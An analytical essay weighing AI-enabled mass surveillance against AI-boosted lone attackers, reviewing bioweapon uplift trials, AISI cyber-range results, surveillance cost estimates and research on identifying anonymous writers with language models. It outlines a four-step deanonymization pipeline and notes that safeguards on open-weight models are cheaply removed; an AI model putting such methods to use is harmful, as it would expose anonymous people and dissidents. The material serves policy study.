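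In the same story, thousands of air testers share their readings under technical privacy protections. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a claim, such as being a citizen of a country, without revealing which citizen they are. These methods can limit what a network reveals, but a government could still require a less private network.

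The line is even less clear with cameras. According to a summary on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin has suggested public cameras and sensors with open-source designs that anyone can verify, which would act as "digital guard dogs" without forming a comprehensive surveillance network. Such a camera might send an alert only when it detects a violent assault, but it would still analyse everyone who walked past. It is closer to the provably beneficial surveillance Nielsen hopes for than to an air filter, and its safety depends on who can change the software.

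### If the defence arrives late

Buterin's examples of societies repairing the damage that technology does include smog and the ozone layer, but people had decades to respond to those problems and might have only weeks to respond to an engineered pandemic. In his reply to the AI 2027 scenario, he argues that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with filters and sensors by then. That is reasonable within the scenario, but a lone attacker could get useful advice from a model long before robots can refit buildings.

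If liability rules prove too weak, Buterin proposes buying time by controlling hardware. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every such chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. In an emergency, the signatories could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The scheme would not cover consumer laptops, which protects privacy but does nothing about a dangerous model that already runs on one. Buterin calls such measures stopgaps, since within five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

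If a proven threat arrived before the filters were in place, Bostrom's reasoning could justify temporary surveillance, but only if the surveillance could start sooner than the filters. He estimates that a worldwide surveillance system would take years to build, and the same effort might instead filter a great deal of air. Governments could connect AI software to existing cameras much faster, but that would leave gaps in private homes, where someone might well prepare an attack. This faster system would therefore offer much less protection than the one Bostrom describes.

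A law authorising temporary surveillance could make the powers lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if the defence meant to replace them was ready. For instance, an independent body might find that enough indoor air met a published standard. The surveillance agency should not measure progress itself, because it would have a reason to find the defence unfinished. Governments might also delay work on the defence if surveillance seemed to have solved the problem.

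Buterin proposes weekly signatures only for AI chips, but a stricter rule for surveillance could use the same idea. The software that analyses the camera footage would stop unless a court, a legislature and an independent privacy authority all renewed its permission. Any one of them could then end the surveillance by refusing, without a successful campaign for repeal. But all three could keep signing out of habit or fear, and switching off the software would not delete what it had already recorded.

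## How far AI has raised the harm an individual can do

The case for even temporary government surveillance depends first on how much AI has changed what one attacker can do. Researchers have studied this most closely in biology and computer security. AI has advanced much further in computer security, where an attack is less likely to kill anyone.

### Separating ability from training

Amodei suspects that people who are able to kill on a large scale are less likely than others to want to. AI could break this link by giving people the ability without the years of training that now come with it.

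Some invented figures show why the size of the effect matters. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 100 want to kill as many others as possible and 10,000 could make a dangerous pathogen. If the two traits were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.01, and a negative correlation would make it smaller. If would-be killers benefited from AI as much as anyone else, tripling the share of people with the ability would raise the expected number to 0.03, and a hundredfold increase would raise it to one.

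In January 2026, Amodei thought AI models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, make a bioweapon from start to finish. He recalls that sceptics first said models only repeated what anyone could find on Google, and later that models offered theory but could not help someone through the whole process.

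### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that represent the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

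Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. That is too few successes to tell much about whether AI helped or hindered. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

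After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely. An analysis chosen after the results are known is also weaker evidence than one planned in advance. Still, AI probably helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of its members learned to keep cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of the others.

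The interval for this estimate includes a doubling of the chance of success, the low end of the range Amodei gave for mid-2025 models, but excludes a tripling. This result does not refute Amodei, because Anthropic did not run the same test.

Participants with access to the models found them less useful than those without access imagined. During the trial, participants with access came to value AI less, while those without it came to value it more. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

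The trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A novice working alone would have to manage all of this himself, though he might have much longer than eight weeks.

### What the trial can say about newer models

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced models could do. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, supports that warning. It reports work by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND on one task, in which participants had to choose the right components and method before doing anything by hand.

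Only 29 people in the AI group used a combination of components and a method that could have worked, and 12 finished the task, so up to 41 per cent of those with a workable plan succeeded. The original analysis had credited 56 people with requesting the right components, which made the manual work seem harder, but many of them had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill may therefore have come from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better.

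This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it does not show how much. The people who planned correctly may also have had better manual skills, and nobody repeated the laboratory work with the newer models. Only another trial could show whether better advice helps people finish more of the laboratory work.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that inexperience is weak protection in any case, because the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher, but very few people in either group completed the whole central sequence.

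Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information from a model as one small step on the long path to an attack, with technical, operational and motivational barriers all along it (*Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, RAND, 2026). She adds that the risk across the whole path is very hard to test, because researchers can study harmless substitutes for some stages but cannot ask volunteers to carry out an attack.

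### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 defined the lower threshold, CB-1, as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It defined the higher threshold, CB-2, as the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

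Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 in June. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model called the judgement on CB-2 much less clear than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". However, Anthropic thought the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 could give only limited help to people who lacked the ability to make such weapons.

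These are Anthropic's own judgements. In the summary of its June assessment, the company cites outside testing by the research organisation METR for its conclusion about automated AI research, but names no outside confirmation of its conclusion about weapons. An outside group, CAIS, did contribute to one of the virology tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, reviews how transparent and verifiable the assessment was, but Simula did not test the model. Anthropic has reasons both to understate and to overstate the danger, since a dangerous model is harder to sell but also strengthens the company's case for regulation.

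The CB-1 finding is consistent with the trial. Help can be meaningful even if most beginners still can't finish, and the models Anthropic assessed were about a year newer than those in the trial.

The statement about well-resourced actors concerns a different kind of attacker, such as a state programme. It already has laboratories and trained staff, so an AI model could make it faster or more inventive without making a lone novice dangerous. Cameras in every home would be a poor way to find such a programme because intelligence agencies can investigate it directly.

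Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to a small number of vetted partners. It sells the public the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that block dangerous work in biology. These safeguards protect the public only while comparable models without them are hard to obtain, and RAND's team found that removing safeguards from capable open-weight models was cheap and easy.

### Attacks on computers

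The evidence of rapid progress is much stronger in computer security, and some of it comes from outside AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and tests whether advanced models can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

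On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range called Zero Energy. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the designers had not deliberately left any way in. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

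The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, that the range had automated protection but no human defenders, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

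AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models might perform better with a larger budget or a human guiding them. The institute tested what the models can do by themselves and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, so the result is only indirect evidence of uplift.

AI's cyber capabilities are also improving quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measures length by how long a human expert would need. At that rate, the best models would progress from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in about 14 months, although AISI cautions that the trend is not a forecast.

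Computer attacks suit AI because a model can do all the work itself, whereas in the biological trial a person had to carry out the model's advice by hand. AI has therefore gone furthest towards replacing training in computer attacks, where one person is less able to kill millions than in biology.

To kill people, an intruder who has taken over a company's network must also reach something their lives depend on, such as hospital equipment or a water supply, and cause harm before staff can switch to manual control or restore the system. Each target needs separate work, whereas a contagious pathogen spreads without further effort by the attacker. Some computer attacks could still kill many people, especially if one flaw gave access to many hospitals or power stations at once.

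### What attackers have used AI for

AI-assisted computer attacks have already happened outside the laboratory. Amodei says they include large-scale espionage for states. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't describe what the AI contributed. Engadget says an AI-powered hack left some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions unavailable for days. Such an outage could cause hardship for people who depend on benefits, but it is far less harmful than mass killing.

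Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed account of how people misuse the company's models, and covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes the company as saying that sophisticated computer attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, because AI supplies labour and tools that only well-funded groups used to have.

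Five of the cases involved biological research that could have supported weapons development. They are weak evidence for Amodei's fear about unskilled attackers, because the users were working scientists. Anthropic could not say that the scientists intended harm and acknowledged that the cases did not prove anyone would use these abilities to develop a weapon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

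Claude's contribution varied between cases. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for experiments that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, which the company traced to a military research institute, so Claude contributed nothing to the application. In another case, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks and used it to plan studies, analyse data and write. The work was still at an early stage. Classifiers had kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, and Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research* reports that none of the five cases involved the Fable or Mythos models.

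Anthropic also found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in a single 30-day period. The people behind them were not necessarily planning attacks, since the same work might lead to a vaccine. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Blocks Suspected Attempts to Use AI for Biological Weapons Research* reports that Andrew Weber, a former US defence official, responded by proposing that only trusted researchers under proper oversight should have access to the most advanced AI tools for biology. His proposal would mean checking perhaps a few thousand specialists instead of the whole population.

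Other users sought help with conventional weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, which apparently involved the Houthi militia. These users tried to develop software for designing weapons such as missiles, armed drones and bombs. CBS News reports that a user linked to Iran had Claude recommend targets among US naval forces and used it to design software for domestic mass surveillance. Most of these users seem to have belonged to states or armed groups, so the cases provide little evidence about people acting alone.

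There is less public evidence about lone killers. Amodei says attackers have already used language models, though not for biological attacks, but he gives no examples. ChatGPT reportedly gave the Tumbler Ridge attacker advice on avoiding another ban, but the conversations are unpublished, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the model made the attack more deadly.

AI models have not removed the need for a human attacker in biology either. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI system had started a biological weapons project on its own or released a pathogen.

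### Whether violent people would use it

Amodei thinks the best objection is that many violent people lack the patience or the desire to use biological weapons. This objection would apply even if a model could guide a novice to one. He adds that a disease is hard to aim at chosen victims.

The trial indirectly supports the point about patience. Its participants received hourly pay, a bonus for finishing and a ready-made laboratory, yet 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and few of those who stayed completed the central tasks. An attacker would have to persist through similar failures in secret and without pay. Hatred might motivate some attackers more than pay motivated the participants, but it would not make them careful.

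In reply, Amodei points to the patience of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. He also expects that advances in biology may eventually allow more selective attacks, which would appeal to people who want to kill a particular group. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he worries about the total risk over several years and millions of potential users, because a single success could kill millions.

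His reply is a convincing reason not to rely on impatience alone. It does not show how likely an attack is, because the hijackers belonged to an organisation that trained and paid them, and patient attackers acting alone are much rarer. The objection would also be weaker if AI took over more of the work. In AISI's test, the model worked without supervision, so nobody had to stay motivated for 15 hours. Laboratory work still requires a person's time and effort, but automated laboratories could reduce both.

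### How close this comes to a Type-1 vulnerability

Nothing in this evidence amounts to a Type-1 vulnerability, which would let a few malicious people devastate civilisation. The novices in the trial mostly failed at a simplified part of the work. Anthropic's models may help with known weapons, but the company does not think they can replace the experts needed for novel ones. The AI systems that broke into AISI's network did something difficult very cheaply, but gaining control of those computers is far less harmful than killing over a billion people.

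Amodei writes of attacks that kill millions, but even 10 million deaths would be less than 1 per cent of Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion. A danger of that size could justify strict controls on AI models and laboratories, but it would not meet the condition that Bostrom's argument for watching everyone requires. Mirror life could more plausibly meet it, since it might destroy far more, but Amodei thinks that only an AI model much more capable than today's could greatly speed up its creation.

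Bostrom's estimate of one plotter per million people implies about 8,000 plotters worldwide. Suppose they all tried to make a pathogen, and each had the same 6.6 per cent chance of completing the central tasks as the trial's internet group, then a 1 in 100 chance of completing the remaining work. About five would succeed without help from AI. No such attack has happened, which suggests that far fewer people try, that the remaining work is much harder, or both.

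AI could make each attempt more likely to succeed by helping with the remaining work, and it might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried by saving them months of effort. The trial measured neither effect. Repeating it with current models would give a better estimate of what a novice can do in a laboratory, but it could not show how many people would want to use that ability to kill.

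## What it costs to monitor everyone with AI

Even a modest rise in the danger from individuals could lead a government to monitor everyone if monitoring were cheap enough.

### The price of human watchers

East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees by 1988, according to the BStU, which kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, which works out to one employee for every 176 people. By 1989 the Stasi also had about 189,000 unofficial collaborators, who reported on their colleagues, friends and fellow pupils. *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, from the German federal archives, gives the ratio as one collaborator for about every 90 citizens.

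Few governments could afford surveillance on the Stasi's scale. Bundesarchiv's *The Official Employees of the MfS* says that the Stasi added more than 3,200 employees a year on average from 1968, and that it had largely freed itself from the limits of the national budget. To match its full-time staff per resident, the United States, with about 342 million residents, would need 1.9 million people. At $131,000 each, the yearly cost of an FBI agent in 2014, they would cost about $255 billion a year, or $745 per resident. This estimate may be too high because many Stasi employees did office work, which would cost less, but it also leaves out the cost of informers.

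The figure for an FBI agent comes from *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014), which compares ways of following a suspect. One agent on foot costs $50 an hour, but the suspect may notice him or drive away. Following someone secretly by car takes about five agents in five cars and costs $275 an hour, or $2.4 million a year. A radio beeper hidden on the suspect's car reduces the team to two people in one car and the cost to between $105 and $113 an hour.

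A GPS tracker makes a much bigger difference because nobody has to follow the car. Over 28 days it costs $240, mostly for the agents' time to attach and remove it, while five cars would cost $184,800. The saving is smaller for a short investigation. On the first day, GPS is 28 times cheaper than the cars. Soltani's summary of the research in *The Cost of Surveillance* (2014) gives this first-day figure. Phone companies could locate a suspect even more cheaply, and one charged $30 for a month.

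Bankston and Soltani were responding to *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they attached a GPS device to a car and tracked it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical ones. Based on this, Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost before. They admit the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary, but it would explain why the Court treated beepers more leniently than GPS.

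They left out the cost of equipment and of reviewing the information. GPS had made it cheap to record a person's movements, but someone still had to interpret them. AI mainly lowers the cost of that interpretation.

### Three estimates

Bostrom wrote in 2019 that if the cost of his High-tech Panopticon fell to about US$140 per person a year, he would expect continuous monitoring of the whole world to cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is a hypothetical cost rather than an estimate, and he does not divide it between tags, computing and staff.

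Whether his percentage is right depends on how one measures GDP. At $140 per person, monitoring the world's roughly 7.7 billion people in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, which was a little under $90 trillion. His claim holds at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. World GDP was then more than $130 trillion, and the cost was about 0.8 per cent of it. However, this adjustment suits the officers' wages better than the equipment, because a poor country pays roughly the world price for cameras and computer chips. In a country with an income of $1,000 per person, $140 would be 14 per cent of income.

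Bostrom adds that at $140 the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime and reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. This would happen only if the system worked as intended, and it would need a large staff before any savings appeared.

In March 2026, Dwarkesh estimated the cost of using AI to monitor the cameras already in the United States, which he puts at 100 million. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data. He assumes that software examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds, that each frame takes 1,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost 10 cents. At that rate, analysing one camera's 8,640 daily frames costs about $315 a year. Analysing the footage from all 100 million cameras costs $31.5 billion a year, or about $92 per resident.

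That sum buys much less surveillance than Bostrom's system would provide. There is only one camera for every three or four residents, and rooms without a camera would go unwatched. If two men take two seconds to exchange a bag, examining one frame every ten seconds gives only a one in five chance of seeing it. Examining one frame a second would raise the cost to $315 billion.

The ACLU's *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) puts the cost of having a Google model analyse a live video stream at roughly 10 cents an hour. Analysing one stream all year would cost $876, about six times Bostrom's figure. The hourly cost is still only a five-hundredth of the $50 for an agent, so under Bankston and Soltani's test, AI analysis would count as a new kind of intrusion, at least where it replaces an agent watching the same video.

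For comparison, these are the costs of each scheme for the whole United States:

| Scheme | Price used | Cost per resident per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the Stasi's ratio | $131,000 per employee | $745 | $255 billion |
| High-tech Panopticon | $140 per person, assumed | $140 | $48 billion |
| Existing cameras, one frame every ten seconds | 10 cents per million tokens | $92 | $31.5 billion |
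| One continuous video stream for each resident | 10 cents per hour | $876 | $300 billion |

The continuous streams would cost slightly more than the Stasi-sized staff but would cover far more of each person's time. An employee who works 2,600 hours a year and is responsible for 176 people can spend about 15 hours on each of them, while the software would analyse all 8,760 hours of each person's year.

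### How fast the price is falling

Dwarkesh expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce his $31.5 billion estimate to about $3 million by 2030. He gives no source for this rate. If the price fell threefold each year, the cost in 2030 would be about $390 million, and if it only halved each year, about $2 billion.

An earlier price gives some reason for caution about assuming that costs fall tenfold a year. In December 2024 the programmer Simon Willison calculated that a Google model could analyse the 68,000 images in his photo library for $1.68, according to Stanley. That is about 40,000 pictures per dollar, while Dwarkesh's assumptions 15 months later give 10,000. If the price had fallen tenfold a year over that period, a dollar would have paid for the analysis of about 700,000 pictures.

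This doesn't disprove Dwarkesh's claim, because he may have had a more capable model in mind, and models differ in how many tokens they use for a picture. But it shows that people can end up paying more even while the price of a fixed ability falls, since they may switch to better models. A police force can keep using the cheapest model to find red cars, but it will probably need a better one to tell whether a man in a kitchen is cooking or making a weapon.

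Willison's price also explains much of the gap between the estimates. At 40,000 pictures per dollar, analysing one picture per second for an hour costs about 9 cents, close to Stanley's price of 10 cents. Analysing one frame every ten seconds from 100 million cameras would cost about $7.8 billion a year at Willison's price, a quarter of Dwarkesh's estimate.

If prices fall, governments may use the savings to analyze more frames, add cameras or run better models. After a tenfold fall, an agency could analyze one frame per second from every camera for the earlier price of one frame every ten seconds. Its total spending would stay the same, but the surveillance would be much more intrusive.

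The exact rate matters less for whether a rich country could afford this, because $31.5 billion is already only about 0.1 per cent of the United States' annual GDP of around $30 trillion.

### What the estimates leave out

Dwarkesh and Stanley estimate only the cost of the analysis. A working system would also need sensors, access to private cameras, data transmission, storage, and people to review and respond to alerts. AI lowers only some of these costs.

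Dwarkesh's scheme can use cameras that someone else has bought, but Bostrom's requires a device for every person. A tag that cost $100 and lasted four years would take $25 of the $140 each year. Buying the first set for 8 billion people would cost $800 billion. AI does little to reduce the cost of making, distributing and repairing the tags.

Getting access to footage could be difficult even where there are many cameras. Shops, landlords and homeowners own many of the cameras in the United States, and their equipment was not built to work as one system. A government would have to buy their footage, persuade them to share it or compel them by law. Better image analysis would make the footage more valuable to the government but would not give it any right to it. AI might make it cheaper to break into the cameras, as Amodei expects, but a democratic government could not openly run a permanent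 programme that way.

AI can make surveillance video cheaper to transmit and store. If each camera recorded one megabit of video per second, a year's footage from one camera would fill about 4 terabytes. At an assumed $15 per terabyte, disks for all 100 million cameras would cost about $6 billion, not counting spare copies, buildings and electricity. A model running beside the camera could instead write a 100-character note about each sampled frame and delete the pictures. A year of notes would take up less than a ten-thousandth of the space, but deleting the pictures would remove the evidence needed to check whether a note was wrong.

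Review and response still depend on people. Suppose the software sent one alert per resident each month, and a reviewer paid at the FBI's rate spent five minutes on each. The United States would need about 131,000 reviewers, at a cost of $17 billion a year. If one alert in a hundred led to a one-hour visit by two officers, the 41 million visits a year would cost another $4 billion. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how staff become a larger share of the total cost as analysis gets cheaper. At Dwarkesh's current price, the staff would cost about two-thirds as much as the analysis. After a tenfold fall in that price, they would account for almost nine-tenths of the combined cost.

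A second, more capable model could check the alerts before a person saw them, which would reduce the number of reviewers needed. Officers would still have to search flats and make arrests, and a mistaken search or arrest does far more harm than an unnecessary five-minute review. A government that wants to save money would be tempted to let officers act on alerts that no person has checked.

Bostrom's $140 per person is supposed to cover officers, tags, computing and storage. If each officer cost as much as an FBI agent, the whole amount would pay for one officer per 935 people and leave nothing for the rest. Officers in poorer countries would cost less, but a worldwide system at that price would still have to let the software make most decisions alone. Cheap analysis has therefore made searching everyone's data affordable well before Bostrom's system of immediate intervention.

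### Searching video in plain language

*The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) quotes more examples of plain-language searches from the Financial Times report, such as searches for a recently repainted vehicle or one that has driven past the same spot several times in a short period. A European official whose country uses the technology in its cities told the newspaper, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects".

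Tools that accept requests in plain language save money on operators as well as on watchers, because officers don't need training to use a menu. Older tools offered only a few dozen preset searches, but users of the newer ones can ask for almost anything. Stanley gives the example of a user who types "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood".

The official's enthusiasm is poor evidence of accuracy, since he did not say how often the searches fail. Stanley quotes academic and industry experts who found that most vision-language models struggle to count or to understand where things are relative to each other. The models may also ignore part of a request or describe things that are not in the picture. To recognise two men exchanging a bag, a model has to count the men, see who is holding the bag and notice when that changes, so this kind of search would expose several of these weaknesses.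 Models have improved a great deal since Stanley wrote in March 2025, so the weaknesses are probably smaller now.

How much accuracy matters depends on how the police use the results. After a murder, a detective can look through 50 clips, discard 45 wrong ones and still save days of work. A system meant to prevent attacks has to detect the right moment in millions of hours of ordinary footage, and it may not get a second chance to detect an attacker it misses. A tool can therefore be very good for investigating crimes and still be inadequate for preventing attacks, as Bostrom has in mind. Sales to police forces are little evidence of whether it can do the latter.

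### Identifying people from what they write

The accuracy of text analysis is easier to test, and the results are more worrying for anyone who writes under a false name. Researchers knew by 2023 that language models could infer personal details, such as a writer's home or job, from ordinary posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could also identify the writer.

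Researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person 25 times, so about 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. For most of the others it gave no answer.

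Each attempt to identify someone cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. A human investigator might need hours for the same work, and an FBI agent costs $50 an hour. Lermen and colleagues agree with an earlier team, Staab and colleagues, that models are dangerous here mainly because they are cheap. A skilled investigator would also recognise the clues the models use.

The researchers also tried the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent appears to have identified nine of them correctly and two wrongly, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

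A larger test shows how a government might search a whole database. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The method has four steps:

- A model reads each user's posts and writes a summary of details such as jobs, interests and places.
- A program converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and picks the 100 closest accounts.
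- A cheap model chooses the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a more capable model checks that one choice.
- The more capable model gives a confidence score, and the researchers accept only matches above a chosen score.

With the cutoff score set so that 99 per cent of accepted matches were right, the method found 45 per cent of the people. Without the third step, in which models compare candidates, it found 4 per cent, and an older technique that did not use language models found 0.1 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the comparison step, which used to require human judgement. It stayed affordable because the expensive model was used on only one candidate for each person.

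Finding people gets harder as the pool of accounts grows, but only slowly. When the researchers accepted 90 per cent accuracy, they found 68 per cent of people in a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55 per cent in the full pool of 89,000. They project about 27 per cent for a pool of 100 million, though that is far larger than any pool they tested.

Lermen and colleagues say that the people in these tests were probably easier to identify than most, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide. People who post little are harder to identify. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments on films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90 per cent accuracy, they matched 3 per cent of users whose profiles had only one film in common, but 48 per cent of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

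The main tests also included only people who had an account to find. Suppose a search for 1,000 people gives 450 right names and 5 wrong ones when all of them have an account in the pool. If only 10 of them had one, the same method might give 4 or 5 right names and still about 5 wrong ones, so about half the names would be wrong. A method whose names are 99 per cent right in the test could be much less reliable in a search of the general population.

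Text is far cheaper to analyse than video. Trying once to identify each of the 342 million people in the United States would cost between about $340 million and $1.4 billion. If a person speaks 16,000 words a day and each word takes 1.3 tokens, a model could process a transcript of everything that person said in a year for about 76 cents at Dwarkesh's price. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, but people already type many of their most private thoughts into phones and computers.

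These low prices make surveillance more dangerous to critics of a government than to careful attackers. Dissidents have to publish something to have any effect, which gives the software text to analyze, while someone planning an attack can avoid writing anything online.

### A system already in use

The American company Flock Safety already provides several things that Dwarkesh's estimate leaves out. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, its platform scans 20 billion vehicles a month, or about two per US resident each day. The company combines the scans in a searchable national database, and when its AI finds a match, the platform sends police officers an alert and directions within seconds.

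Flock's example suggests that access is less of an obstacle than it appears. A government does not have to connect thousands of separate camera networks if a company has already done so and will sell it the results. Flock has also solved much of the transmission problem by concentrating on vehicles, because describing them takes far less data than describing everything in a street. But the police still have to find the vehicle and decide what to do with the driver.

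The Flaw describes the arrest of a man named Upchurch after the system produced an alert. He later settled with the arresting officer for $35,000, and the federal judge who approved the settlement reportedly said that "Flock Flocked up". One case cannot show how often the alerts are wrong. To measure that, an independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of alerts against the actual vehicles, including alerts that officers ignored, since drivers rarely learn about those.

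Even a very low error rate could produce many mistakes at this scale. If the software misread one scan in 10,000, it would make 2 million errors a month. Most would match no wanted vehicle and have no effect. But if one misreading in 1,000 matched a vehicle on a police list, there would be 2,000 false alerts a month, each of which could send armed officers after an innocent driver. These rates are invented, but Upchurch's settlement is an actual cost of a single mistake. At Stanley's price of 10 cents an hour, it would have paid for 40 years of continuous video analysis from one camera.

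## Warning signs before lone attacks

Cheap analysis can prevent an attack only if the attacker does something recognisable beforehand. Researchers have looked for such signs mainly among people who carried out shootings and bombings, because there have been enough of those attacks to study statistically.

### What people noticed before mass shootings

In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) used police files to study 63 attackers for the FBI. They started with 160 shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, then left out fights that had escalated and cases in which the police had collected too little about the attacker's earlier life. Two researchers independently recorded 104 details about each case, and a third person who had also read the file helped them settle disagreements.

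The shooters had worried other people in 4.7 ways on average. The most common worries concerned their mental health (62 per cent), their dealings with other people (57 per cent) and leakage (56 per cent), in which an attacker states or hints at violent intent to someone else before the attack. One shooter, for example, talked to a petrol station clerk about killing "a family". Seven of the eight shooters under 18 leaked their intent, compared with about half of the adults.

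Somebody noticed at least one worrying behaviour in every case. The most common response was to talk to the future attacker (83 per cent), and in 54 per cent of cases at least one person did nothing. In 41 per cent, someone reported a worrying behaviour to the police. Yet none of the people who noticed leakage told the police of it. Silver and colleagues suggest that these people may have feared overreacting, or not known how the police would respond.

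In 26 of these shootings, someone had alerted the police beforehand. The sample contains only attacks that took place, so it leaves out any case in which a report led the police to stop someone. The 26 shootings therefore don't show that telling the police is useless.

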